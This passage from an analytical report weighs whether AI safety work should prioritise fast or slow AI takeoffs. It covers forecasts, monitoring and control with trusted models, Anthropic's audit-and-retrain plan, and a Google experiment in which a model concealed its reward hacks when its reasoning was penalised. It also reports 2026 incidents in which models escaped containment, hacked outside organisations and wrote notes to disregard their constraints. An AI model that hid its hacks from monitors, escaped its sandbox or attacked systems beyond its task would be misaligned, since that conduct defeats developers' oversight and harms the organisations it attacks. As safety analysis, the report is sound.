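Four doublings in a year would multiply the value of a fixed stock of chips by 16, at least for experiments like these, and greatly ease the bottleneck. But when Jaffe and Sherburn measured final performance, they found a steady doubling every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The results may differ because human scores level off as experiments continue, so a slightly better score counts as a large saving in computing power. The problems were also small compared with training a frontier model, and the researchers chose them in advance.

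AI does worse at deciding what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers went on to publish. AI agents matched human researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This method penalizes good ideas that nobody else had, so it may understate what the models can do.

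All of this describes AI research that people still direct. Huxiu reports that at OpenAI, agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks without help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. That is fast improvement, but still far from full automation. The 2026 evidence is more useful for estimating how soon AI research might be fully automated than for estimating the value of *r* afterward. METR (2026), reviewing an Anthropic risk report in May, criticized it for overlooking the possibility that AI R&D would accelerate substantially before full automation. If it does, takeoff will have a less clear starting point, and some of the gains that forecasts assign to the first year after automation will have arrived earlier and more gradually.

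### The skeptics' case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known skeptical view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions change slowly and are especially cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that some abilities require real-world experience. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, needed years of driving to improve reliability. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), they observe that scientists publish far more papers than they used to without a matching increase in progress, and warn that AI could add more papers without removing the bottleneck to progress.

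Slow adoption is a good argument against an economic explosion but a weaker one against a software takeoff, which could happen inside a single company before its customers changed how they work. The argument about experience applies more directly, because takeoff as defined here ends when AI far exceeds people in almost *all* areas, and AI can't learn everything about factories, medicine or politics by running experiments on itself.

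The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 count against skeptical views based on the claim that AI cannot do original research. They are less informative about research in general. A computer can check a proof quickly and with little computing power, but finding out whether a new training method works at scale may take months and a large share of a company's chips.

### A working range

AI took about three years to progress from GPT-4 to the models of 2026. Making that much progress again in one year would be extraordinary, but it might not take AI from human level to far beyond it. Ten years' worth of progress in one year probably would. Forethought's two figures therefore suggest a probability of fast takeoff between 20% and 60%, before allowing for anything the model omits.

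Several of the omissions are reasons to lower the estimate. Experiments may limit progress more than the model assumes, real-world skills may lag, and a company or government might stop the process partway. Growth in computing power during the takeoff is a reason to raise the estimate. A probability of 10% to 50% seems defensible, with 30% as a working estimate. This is a judgment, and someone who gives more weight to Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably go below 10%.

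The table below shows the value of added work for the fast world relative to the slow one, assuming that added work raises the chance of success equally in both. The slow world here includes intermediate takeoffs.

| Assumptions | Fast takeoff 10% likely | 30% likely | 50% likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic returns, slow world certain to get 100,000 researcher-years | 11 | 43 | 100 |
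| Same, but slow world equally likely to get 10,000 or 190,000 | 2.1 | 8.1 | 19 |
| Slower diminishing returns (η = 0.5), slow world certain to get 100,000 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 10 |
| Slower diminishing returns and uncertain workforce | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 |

Prioritizing fast takeoffs is better in every cell except the bottom left. Raising the probability of a fast takeoff from 10% to 50% multiplies the ratio by nine, while moving from the top row to the bottom divides it by about 19. A funder who already accepts the 10% to 50% range would therefore probably learn more from a better estimate of how much work a slow takeoff would attract, and how quickly the returns to that work would diminish, than from another takeoff forecast.

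## Why would fast-takeoff worlds come first?

People who would prioritize fast takeoffs argue that they are more dangerous, leave less time for safety work, and are the only takeoffs in which outsiders must act before the danger is visible.

### Danger and trial and error

The argument from danger starts with how engineers usually work, which is to try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) argues that if this loop works for AI alignment, people probably survive. The worlds in which AI kills everyone are therefore mostly ones where the loop fails, and anyone who wants to reduce the risk should work on those. A fast takeoff is an obvious example, because if capabilities jump suddenly, the first system to make the jump has to be right on the first try.

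The weak step in this argument is concluding that work should go where most of the danger is, because that work may not reduce total risk the most. Suppose fast takeoffs are 30% likely and end badly 90% of the time, while slow ones end badly 20% of the time. Fast takeoffs then contribute 27 percentage points of risk and slow ones 14, so fast takeoffs account for about two-thirds of the total. But if a project could remove either 1% of the risk from fast takeoffs or 5% of the risk from slow ones, the first option would lower total risk by 0.27 points and the second by 0.7. In this example, work on slow takeoffs is the better choice if it removes more than about twice as large a share of their risk. One reader of the essay raised a similar worry, that technical progress usually comes from trial and error, so we should expect less from work that has to do without it.

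Wentworth gave a better reason for his conclusion when critics pressed him in the comments. He argued that ordinary debugging happens without help from alignment researchers, because customers complain, engineers file bug reports and companies pay testers. More debugging adds nothing if this is already enough, and a little more won't help if it falls far short.

A commenter objected that feedback comes in degrees. Trial and error might work well enough to get most of the way to a safe system, and extra research might then cover the rest. Wentworth replied that such cases are too rare to matter, since a near miss would be a coincidence. The commenter answered that the middle cases might still be the best target even if they made up only 5% of cases.

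In Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty, if the amount of trial and error needed could lie anywhere across six orders of magnitude, 10% more of it turns failure into success in only about 0.7% of cases. Wentworth is right that this is a small share, but the share is just as small for problems that trial and error can't solve, if their difficulty is equally uncertain. However, if companies already spend a thousand times as much on debugging as anyone spends on those problems, a 10% increase is a thousand times as expensive for debugging. So Wentworth's better reason is about how much work other people will do, and has little to do with danger.

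Even if we accept the argument, it doesn't single out fast takeoffs. Wentworth writes that fast takeoff and AI that deceives its developers are among the most immediately dangerous ways for the loop to fail, but not among the most robust. He puts more weight on training that hides problems and on people not knowing what to look for. In one of his examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. It works perfectly, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. In a historical example, leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, but its damage to people's brains showed up only after decades of large-scale use. If an AI system did harm that took twenty years to notice, a five-year takeoff would give developers no more useful feedback about it than a five-day one.

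Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, tries to imagine iterative design working on a fictional AI roughly equal to a team of a thousand fast-thinking people with IQs of 150. Its developers have trained it, imperfectly, to accept correction and shutdown. They read its reasoning, study its internals, set traps for it and try to improve it step by step. Harms thinks this would probably fail, but unlike Wentworth, he doesn't think anyone can be sure it would. He sorts Wentworth's problems into three groups and guesses, on the high side, a 25% chance of doom from sudden jumps in capability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about the goal. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%.

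On those numbers, ruling out sudden jumps would raise the chance of success only from 11% to 15%, while ruling out deception would raise it to about 23% and clearing up the confusion to about 38%. Harms's estimates were tentative, and the jump he had in mind was modest, from an IQ of 150 to 170, so the risk from a real fast takeoff could easily be higher than 25%. Still, on his figures, most of the risk would remain even without any jumps.

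In a comment on Harms's post, Wentworth wrote that training can only reward an AI for text that looks like an honest search of its own mind, not for the search itself. He added that people who rely on a measurable proxy for what they care about are usually measuring something else. If he is right, extra time for testing is worth less than it seems, and slow takeoffs are more dangerous than people who make the argument from danger assume.

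### Catastrophe without a jump

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow failure and a more abrupt one that can grow out of it, neither of which requires a sudden jump in AI capability. In the slow failure, AI becomes very good at achieving goals that people can measure but less reliable at achieving the ones they care about. For example, it reduces reported crimes without necessarily preventing crime, and raises people's wealth on paper without giving them more control over resources. For a while people notice these problems and fix them. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct, while many people are still getting richer and experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

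The abrupt failure begins with AI systems that seek influence. Training rewards good performance, but a system that seeks influence also has reason to perform well, so training may not filter it out. Such systems behave well while people could still recover from a revolt. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster weakens society, many automated systems fail at once, and people can't regain control. Christiano notes that a society that handles small failures well may never have a medium-sized one that would frighten it into action. He calls fast takeoff a key risk factor but is "scared even if we have several years", which this report would call an intermediate takeoff.

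*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) goes further and doesn't assume any coordinated power-seeking by AI. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60% of US output goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies and states that keep relying on people lose out to those that don't, and ordinary people lose their leverage.

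The obvious remedies can move the problem somewhere else. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would depend for their living on a state that no longer relied on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to oil-funded states, which have less reason to listen to their citizens. They expect people to notice at least some of this, but companies profiting from automation would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and AI surveillance could make protest much less effective.

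*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) considers this kind of scenario unlikely because all the feedback in it makes matters worse, whereas people have often resisted new technologies or changed how they used them. Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, some of it before the most advanced systems exist, because people will react to what they think is coming. The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and explain why it might fail. But neither paper measures how strong the resistance would be, and the danger of a slow takeoff depends heavily on that. Conflict could also make things worse. Jedlička argues that it makes more futures possible, including sudden breaks, but doesn't claim that those futures are safer.

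Christiano thinks fast and slow takeoffs would pose much the same basic problems, except that in a fast takeoff they would arise inside one AI lab instead of across society, so progress on them helps at either speed. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, say that making each AI do what its designers intend is not enough to prevent the danger they describe, and they call for help from economics, political science and other fields. A safety field that prepared only for fast takeoffs would do little about that danger. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it, so extra work might achieve a great deal or almost nothing.

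Some survey evidence shows how researchers divide the risk, although it is now old. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. Seventy-five replied. One of the scenarios was the classic story of a system that suddenly becomes superintelligent and takes over. The median estimate for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5% and the average between 15% and 18%, with the rest going to "other scenarios". The respondents therefore put most of the risk outside the classic story, and 69% of them had lowered their estimate for it since entering the field.

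That doesn't show that most of the risk lies in slow takeoffs. A war or the misuse of AI could also follow a fast one, and the survey notes that respondents may have lowered their estimates only because they expected another disaster to come first. They also disagreed widely, and their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The table shows how dangerous slow takeoffs (including intermediate ones) would have to be to account for more than half of the total risk. Someone who thinks most of the risk comes from fast takeoffs has to believe that slow takeoffs are less dangerous than that.

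| Probability of a fast takeoff | If fast takeoffs end badly 90% of the time | If fast takeoffs end badly 50% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | above 10% | above 6% |
| 30% | above 39% | above 21% |
| 50% | above 90% | above 50% |

If fast takeoffs are 30% likely, which is the working estimate, someone who is very pessimistic about them can still think they carry most of the risk, provided that slow takeoffs end in catastrophe less than about 40% of the time. If fast takeoffs are only 10% likely, a 10% chance of catastrophe in a slow takeoff is enough to shift most of the risk to slow ones. Neither Christiano nor Kulveit and colleagues give a figure that would settle the matter.

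### Scarcity

The argument from scarcity works even if fast takeoffs account for only a minority of the risk. Cotton-Barratt and Ord used it to argue for focusing research on fast takeoffs. They describe that focus as a hedge, which makes sense even for people who hope for and expect a slow takeoff. A commenter on a later post argued that if the two are equally likely, today's money should go to fast takeoffs, because funders who are more reluctant can pay for work on slow ones later.

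Early work can miss its target. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such work nearsighted, and their own example shows how quickly guesses about future AI can become outdated. They compared AI that has a clear internal design with AI modeled on the brain, which would be hard to understand and control but perhaps also slow to improve itself. The leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks whose workings are hard to understand, so any research from 2014 that relied on a clear design is of little direct use for them.

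Hanson has made this objection most forcefully. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he imagines asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction and police invasions of privacy. He argues that they would have had no idea where to begin, and that setting up a field to study these problems would have been absurd. He thinks it makes sense to build up a field only shortly before it is needed.

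This weakens the case for fast takeoffs more if a funder can save money for later. If safety work today is a fifth as useful as work by people who have seen the AI they are trying to make safe, a funder who could save for a slow takeoff would get five times as much from each dollar as by spending it now. At a 30% probability of fast takeoff, the fast world's advantage under the simplest assumptions falls from a factor of 43 to about 9. Under the assumptions least favorable to the fast world, it falls from 2.2 to about 0.4, so saving for the slow world is better.

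Wei Dai, in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, doubts that saving resources for later works so well. Once the warning signs are clear, plenty of other people will offer money, but too few researchers will be able to use it. Researchers who sit idle today also won't produce more researchers later. If Wei Dai is right, the choice is between working today on fast-takeoff worlds and working today on slow-takeoff worlds. Both kinds of work would be nearsighted, so the discount for nearsightedness roughly cancels out and fast-takeoff worlds keep their advantage.

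The argument could also fail if a large workforce cannot make up for a lack of time. In the discussion below that post, Hanson argued that solving problems depends mostly on total resources rather than time. Others disagreed. One compared alignment to discovering general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and that fifty Einsteins would not have found it fifty times as fast. Another guessed that a software project's output is proportional to the time spent multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers.

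Suppose 200 researchers have five years before a fast takeoff overtakes them, while 10,000 researchers have ten years in the slow case. The totals are 1,000 and 100,000 researcher-years, as in the earlier examples. If the programmer's rule is right, though, the slow world gets only about 3.5 times as much done, so its advantage is much smaller than the difference in headcount.

Hiring one more person still helps the fast world far more, because a newcomer adds very little to the slow world's 10,000 people. But starting a year earlier raises output by 20% in the fast world and 10% in the slow one. With logarithmic returns and a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, the early start is worth slightly more in the slow world once we weight each world by its probability. So scarcity is a good reason to put additional people on problems that matter in fast takeoffs, but it has little bearing on long research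 programs whose steps have to happen in order, which need to start early in either case.

### Whether society has to act early

In 2017, Hanson wrote that, as far as he could tell, foom was still the main reason for society to be concerned about AI risk, though he did not object to developers taking care to control their own systems. He noted that firms and governments are already more powerful than individuals, yet we keep them in check through law, competition, social norms and politics without studying how they work inside. In his view, AI should be manageable in the same way unless one system becomes more powerful than the rest of the world before anyone can respond. In that case, safety depends on the system's initial design, which someone has to work on in advance.

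He meant this as a reason to do less work on AI risk. He thought foom was unlikely, so he concluded that the work was worth much less to society than its supporters believed. People who think foom is likely can accept the same reasoning and reach the opposite conclusion.

Foom in Hanson's sense is also narrower than fast takeoff. It requires one initially small project to overtake everyone else within hours to months. If several companies automated their research at about the same time and all reached superintelligence within six months, that would be a fast takeoff but not foom. A 30% probability of fast takeoff therefore implies a lower probability, possibly much lower, of the scenario that Hanson thinks would justify early work. But competition is less of a safeguard than he suggests if it is between AI systems that nobody controls.

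Wei Dai replied with four reasons for urgency that apply without foom:

- Property rights may not protect people from AI systems that are far more capable than they are, even if many such systems exist.
- Aligned AI may be expensive to design and run, so if unaligned systems come first, aligned ones may never catch up.
- AI may take over the economy slowly by its own standards but quickly by ours, leaving little time to solve alignment.
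- Superintelligent AI could manipulate people's beliefs and values, and people without an equally capable AI on their side could not defend themselves.

Hanson might object that a reason to fear something isn't always a reason to work on it early. In the AI Impacts interview, he made roughly this complaint about Christiano's account of slow failure, saying it explained why things might go badly but not why anyone had to start so far in advance. The complaint applies to Wei Dai's points about property rights and manipulation, since people can sometimes leave even a severe problem until they know more about it. The other two points do concern timing. If the first widely used systems gain a lasting advantage, alignment methods have to be ready when companies release those systems, even if takeoff lasts ten years.

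Hanson's advice to wait also depended on human-level AI being far away. In the interview he estimated that it was at least a century off. In the exchange with Wei Dai he called a 15% chance of human labor becoming obsolete within ten years "crazy extreme" and offered to bet against it. That part of his case is much weaker in 2026, because even people who doubt the recent forecasts of automated AI research can no longer assume they have a century to prepare.

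His reasoning about sudden progress still holds, and it doesn't depend on short timelines. He said that if AI were two centuries away on average but could arrive all at once in any year, the chance of its arriving next year would be about one in 200, and even that would be enough to justify acting now. He thought it safe to wait if progress was gradual, because the date would be easier to foresee. But human-level AI may now be only a few years away, so much of the benefit of waiting has gone, whether progress is sudden or gradual.

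Hanson also worried that if people raise the alarm too early, the public will learn to dismiss such warnings before the real problem arrives. That is a reason to be careful with public campaigns, but it matters little for research that few people outside the field hear about.

Another comment in the same discussion points out that speed matters less than whether warning comes early enough to move resources to the problem. A fast takeoff could leave time to respond if clear signs appeared several years ahead. A slow takeoff might give three years' notice of a problem that takes ten years to solve, so work would have to start seven years before the warning.

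## Does a slower takeoff give safety work a better chance of success?

A slower takeoff probably gives safety work a better chance of success, but the extra time only helps if people can see what is going wrong, find the cause and fix it before the next system arrives. A slow takeoff makes each of these steps easier but doesn't guarantee any of them.

### What extra time could buy

Most simply, a slower takeoff could let researchers study the dangerous systems, or close relatives of them, instead of guessing what they will be like. This works only if each design stays current for longer than researchers need to understand it. Suppose a takeoff passes through three very different kinds of AI, and researchers need a year to understand each one. If the takeoff lasts five years, each kind lasts 20 months, which leaves eight months for useful work on it. If the takeoff lasts six months, it ends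 before researchers understand even the first kind.

A change in AI design could also make alignment harder. Forethought points out that today's models learn a lot about human values from their training text, so developers can teach them to act on those values without too much trouble. A system trained from scratch to win strategy games might be much harder to align. If takeoff is slow because current methods have stalled, developers will be looking for new ones, which may not give models the same knowledge of human values.

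Researchers would also have weaker systems to test their methods on. This helps if the weaker system fails in the same way as the stronger one would, people notice the failure and survive it, and the fix still works on the stronger system. Some failures don't meet the first condition. For example, the influence-seeking systems that Christiano described would give no warning while a revolt was likely to fail. Testers can give an AI fake opportunities to misbehave, but this works only while the AI can't tell them from real ones.

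The third possible benefit is AI labor. Once AI can do a research job, a funder can hire as many copies as it can afford, without finding and training people. If a developer assigned 10,000 AI researchers, each as productive as a person, to safety for two months, they would do nearly 1,700 researcher-years of work, more than the earlier examples assumed for an entire fast takeoff. So getting a lot of AI labor doesn't require a slow takeoff.

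A slower takeoff may be necessary for checking the results of safety work. If 100 people can each properly check five results a week, they can check 4,000 in eight weeks and 52,000 in two years. AI also has to become good at safety research before it becomes too dangerous to trust, and Fable 5's weak performance at choosing between safety proposals suggests that AI isn't good at it yet.

AI could do some of the checking too. According to Forethought, the most workable ways to prevent AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to keep stronger ones in check, for instance by monitoring them and securing critical systems against them. The faster capabilities rise, the further the best trusted model falls behind the best model available. If it takes six months to establish that a model is trustworthy, the trusted model is half a year behind at the usual pace of progress. If AI makes ten years' worth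 of progress in a year, the same six-month delay puts the trusted model five years' worth of normal progress behind, which would be a bit like using GPT-3 to supervise the models of 2026.

A slower takeoff would also give institutions longer to respond. Forethought expects this to help most with problems that nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming, such as pandemics and wars between great powers, and least with the corruption of human values. To use that time, officials would have to learn about a problem early enough, agree on what it is and have the power to act, and someone would have to pay for the extra work. Officials might also have to start over on policy partway through. If AI put a large share of people out of work in the third year of a takeoff, policies from the first year might no longer fit the politics or the economy.

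### The bumpers plan

Some developers are already planning around trial and error. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 proposal by Sam Bowman, argues that developers probably won't understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a training method will work, so they should get good at noticing when it hasn't.

The plan is for early AGI, about as capable as a human expert in at least some important fields. The developer trains a model and audits it at several points along the way. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, staff look for the likely cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, change something and try again. Once the audits stop finding problems, the developer releases the model and keeps monitoring it. A serious warning sign after release restarts the process. If attempts keep failing in the same way, the developer changes plans and tries to explain why alignment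 looks so hard.

Anthropic has already done this on a small scale. Audits of partially trained versions of Claude 3.7 found the model gaming its coding tasks, and changes to the training partly fixed the problem.

Bowman doesn't expect any one test to be reliable, but he thinks half a dozen good ones would catch any plausible early AGI that was dangerously misaligned. That depends on how independent the tests are. If each of six tests misses 30% of misaligned models and the misses are independent, together they miss only 0.07%. If they all miss the same models, they still miss 30%. Bowman therefore wants researchers who know every test to build misaligned models designed to get past them. If the researchers succeed, the tests need work, but failure would be only weak evidence of safety because there are many ways for a model to be misaligned.

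A simple calculation shows when to trust a passing test result. Suppose each training attempt produces an aligned model with probability *a*, and the tests miss a misaligned model with probability *m*. If attempts are independent and every aligned model passes, a model that passes is aligned with probability *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*m*).

| Chance that an attempt produces an aligned model (*a*) | Chance that the tests miss a misaligned model (*m*) | Average attempts before a pass | Chance that the model that passes is aligned |
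| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1% | 2 | 99% |
| 10% | 1% | 9 | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 5 | 53% |
| 1% | 1% | 50 | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 9 | 9% |

A slow takeoff gives the developer time for all these attempts, but if *a* and *m* stay the same, it doesn't make a pass any more trustworthy. The second and last rows are worrying because the developer can't tell them apart by the number of attempts. In both, the developer sees about eight failures and then a success, but the model is almost certainly aligned in one case and almost certainly misaligned in the other.

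Extra time helps only if the developer learns something from each failure that raises *a*. If the changes mostly teach the model to get past the tests, they raise *m* instead. Anthropic acknowledges this. Bowman thinks a developer with an excellent and varied set of tests might run the loop thousands of times without much damage, while one with only two or three tests could run into trouble after a handful.

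The plan also depends on AI staying near human level for a while. Bowman expects both the training methods and the tests to become less reliable once AI is substantially better than people at reasoning. He hopes that by then trustworthy human-level AI will be doing much of the safety research. If AI passes through the human-level range in three weeks, a developer may not have time to rewind and retrain even once. Rivals and regulators also have to let the developer take the time it needs.

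### When training hides the problem

The main objection is that developers can only train away the problems they see. Hidden problems remain, and the training may create more of them by rewarding a model for looking well behaved. Wentworth gave this as one of the main reasons that iterative design fails. It is a particular problem for those who put their hopes in a slow takeoff, because more time means more rounds of training against the same warning signs.

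Google published a small but useful test of this in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

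During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Meanwhile, signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. So the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model to mention its hacks less often.

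If the signs of hacking in the solutions track the number of hacks, we can roughly combine these figures. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned 89 and did not mention 11. By the end there would be 126 hacks, of which it mentioned 80 and did not mention 46, so the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. Someone who only counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have reported a big improvement while the behavior was getting worse.

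This is good evidence that the problem is real, but it doesn't show that the model was scheming. The penalty discouraged certain words, and the model wrote fewer of them. It still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, and researchers could find others by looking at the solutions. Bowman's plan relies on roughly this kind of result, where one test still works after another is spoiled.

Dragan and Popa cite the result to illustrate why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. This policy protects the reasoning from direct pressure, but not fully from a developer who keeps changing other parts of the training until the reasoning looks clean, because that also selects for models that pass the check. A developer could hold back a few tests and use them rarely, but that means going without useful information during training, which is hard when a rival is about to release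 something.

### OpenAI's record in 2026

A visible problem is useful as a warning only if someone corrects it. OpenAI had several visible problems in 2026, so its record is a reasonable test of whether developers correct them.

The most serious incident came in July. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models in an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escapes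 in the preceding weeks. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the post came out in August. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had missed some training runs in which models used tools. The new system covered all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for its more capable models, and used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored. After a serious alert, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

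OpenAI handled the next failure somewhat better. On September 20, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time OpenAI's own monitors caught it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the mechanism for stopping the model failed. By November OpenAI had a system that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the system itself went down, the output of OpenAI's frontier research models also stopped.

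OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks and OpenAI wasn't satisfied with its safeguards against unauthorized behavior. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

This is evidence that time helps. OpenAI learned of the problem from a victim in July and from its own monitors in September, and by November it had replaced the part that failed in September. But most of these changes lower *m* in the table or limit the damage from a miss. They make it easier to catch and stop a misaligned model, but don't show that OpenAI has become better at training aligned ones. It says it is applying its alignment methods at more stages of training, but has published less evidence about how well that works. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for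 frontier AI training* still presents a full, evidence-based safety argument for a training run as a goal.

Outsiders also learned about many of the problems late. In September, OpenAI published six reports of concerning behavior, including one in which an unreleased model wrote notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*). By mid-October, 19 cases had been published, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the latest four as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. California alleges that there were at least 80 incidents and that OpenAI disclosed only 28 (Focal News, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches*).

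We can't tell from these counts whether the models were becoming more dangerous, because better monitoring finds more incidents and OpenAI decides which ones to publish. OpenAI did start to allow closer outside scrutiny. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes how the company brought in four groups to evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

A warning at one company doesn't necessarily slow another. After OpenAI's first pause, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might warrant a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models hacked into three organizations during testing.

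The pace of corrections matters most to whether a slower takeoff helps safety work. OpenAI took about four months to get from the July attack to the November stopping system. A ten-year takeoff has room for 30 rounds of that length, and a two-year takeoff has room for six. If AI made ten years' worth of progress in one year, four months would cover more than three years of progress. That is about the gap between GPT-4 and the models of 2026, so by the time the repair was ready, AI systems would no longer resemble the one that failed. AIs doing the engineering might shorten the cycle, but people would still have to decide whether to trust the repair.

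Governments were slower. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California sued four months after the attack and accused OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. Any court order will take even longer.

A safeguard that already works when takeoff begins depends less on the speed of takeoff. A system that can stop a model in 35 seconds is fast enough for almost any takeoff, provided the model hasn't found a way around it. Finding the cause of a failure and redesigning the training, however, take months. Work done now on monitors and ways to stop a model could therefore help at either speed, and in a slow takeoff it could also reveal the failures that researchers need to study.

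### Small steps and clear thresholds

The argument so far assumes that gradual progress is easier to correct. But the 2020 post on takeoff speeds and bad outcomes warned that it may also be harder to stop, because people can more easily object to a single, obviously dangerous step than to a series of small ones.

If a slow takeoff consisted of twenty steps that each carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 18%. A project that announced an 18% risk in one step would probably meet fierce resistance, but a 1% risk may seem too small to justify a delay. Each step that goes well also makes the next one look safer. By the time the danger is clear, businesses and governments may depend on AI too heavily to switch it off.

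The post's examples are the first nuclear weapons, which some scientists feared might ignite the atmosphere, and the particle collider at CERN. In both cases scientists investigated the fears, found no real danger, and went ahead. This shows that people will look carefully before crossing a clear line, but not that they will stop if they find a danger, since they found none in either case. The post leaves open what would have happened if the answers had been less reassuring.

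A fast takeoff might not have a clear threshold. A software explosion depends on *r*, which nobody can measure directly, and a company could start one by giving its AI researchers a little more freedom and a few more chips each week. The argument is strongest for a fast takeoff with an obvious trigger, such as one very large training run.

Even when progress is gradual, people can set thresholds that trigger safety measures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets them for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches its Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to reduce the risks during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed development and paused internal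 work that didn't meet stricter security standards. OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

So an artificial threshold did slow OpenAI down before anyone was sure that the model had crossed it. We can't say how much of the slowdown was due to the threshold, because OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face attack, which had happened only weeks earlier.

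The threshold didn't stop OpenAI for long. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* set out the stronger safeguards the model would need for release. By mid-November two newer models had the same rating. None of this breaks the rule, which requires safeguards but doesn't forbid building such models. But OpenAI wrote the rule and decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and its leaders can overrule the internal group that advises them. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause if its models reached certain capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). An AI company can rewrite its own threshold when a model gets close to it, which the physicists at CERN couldn't do with the one they were worried about.

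## If fast-takeoff worlds look nearly hopeless, should planners set them aside?

If nothing anyone does now can change how a fast takeoff ends, more work on that scenario achieves nothing, however likely it is. A planner could then choose between projects as though takeoff will be slow. A commenter on *Why I funded PIBBSS* (Kidd, 2024), which explains a grant to a program for basic alignment research, reasoned roughly this way. The commenter expected developers to rush ahead with easier methods that rely on a slow takeoff, and thought people would probably be fine if takeoff was slow and would die if it was fast.

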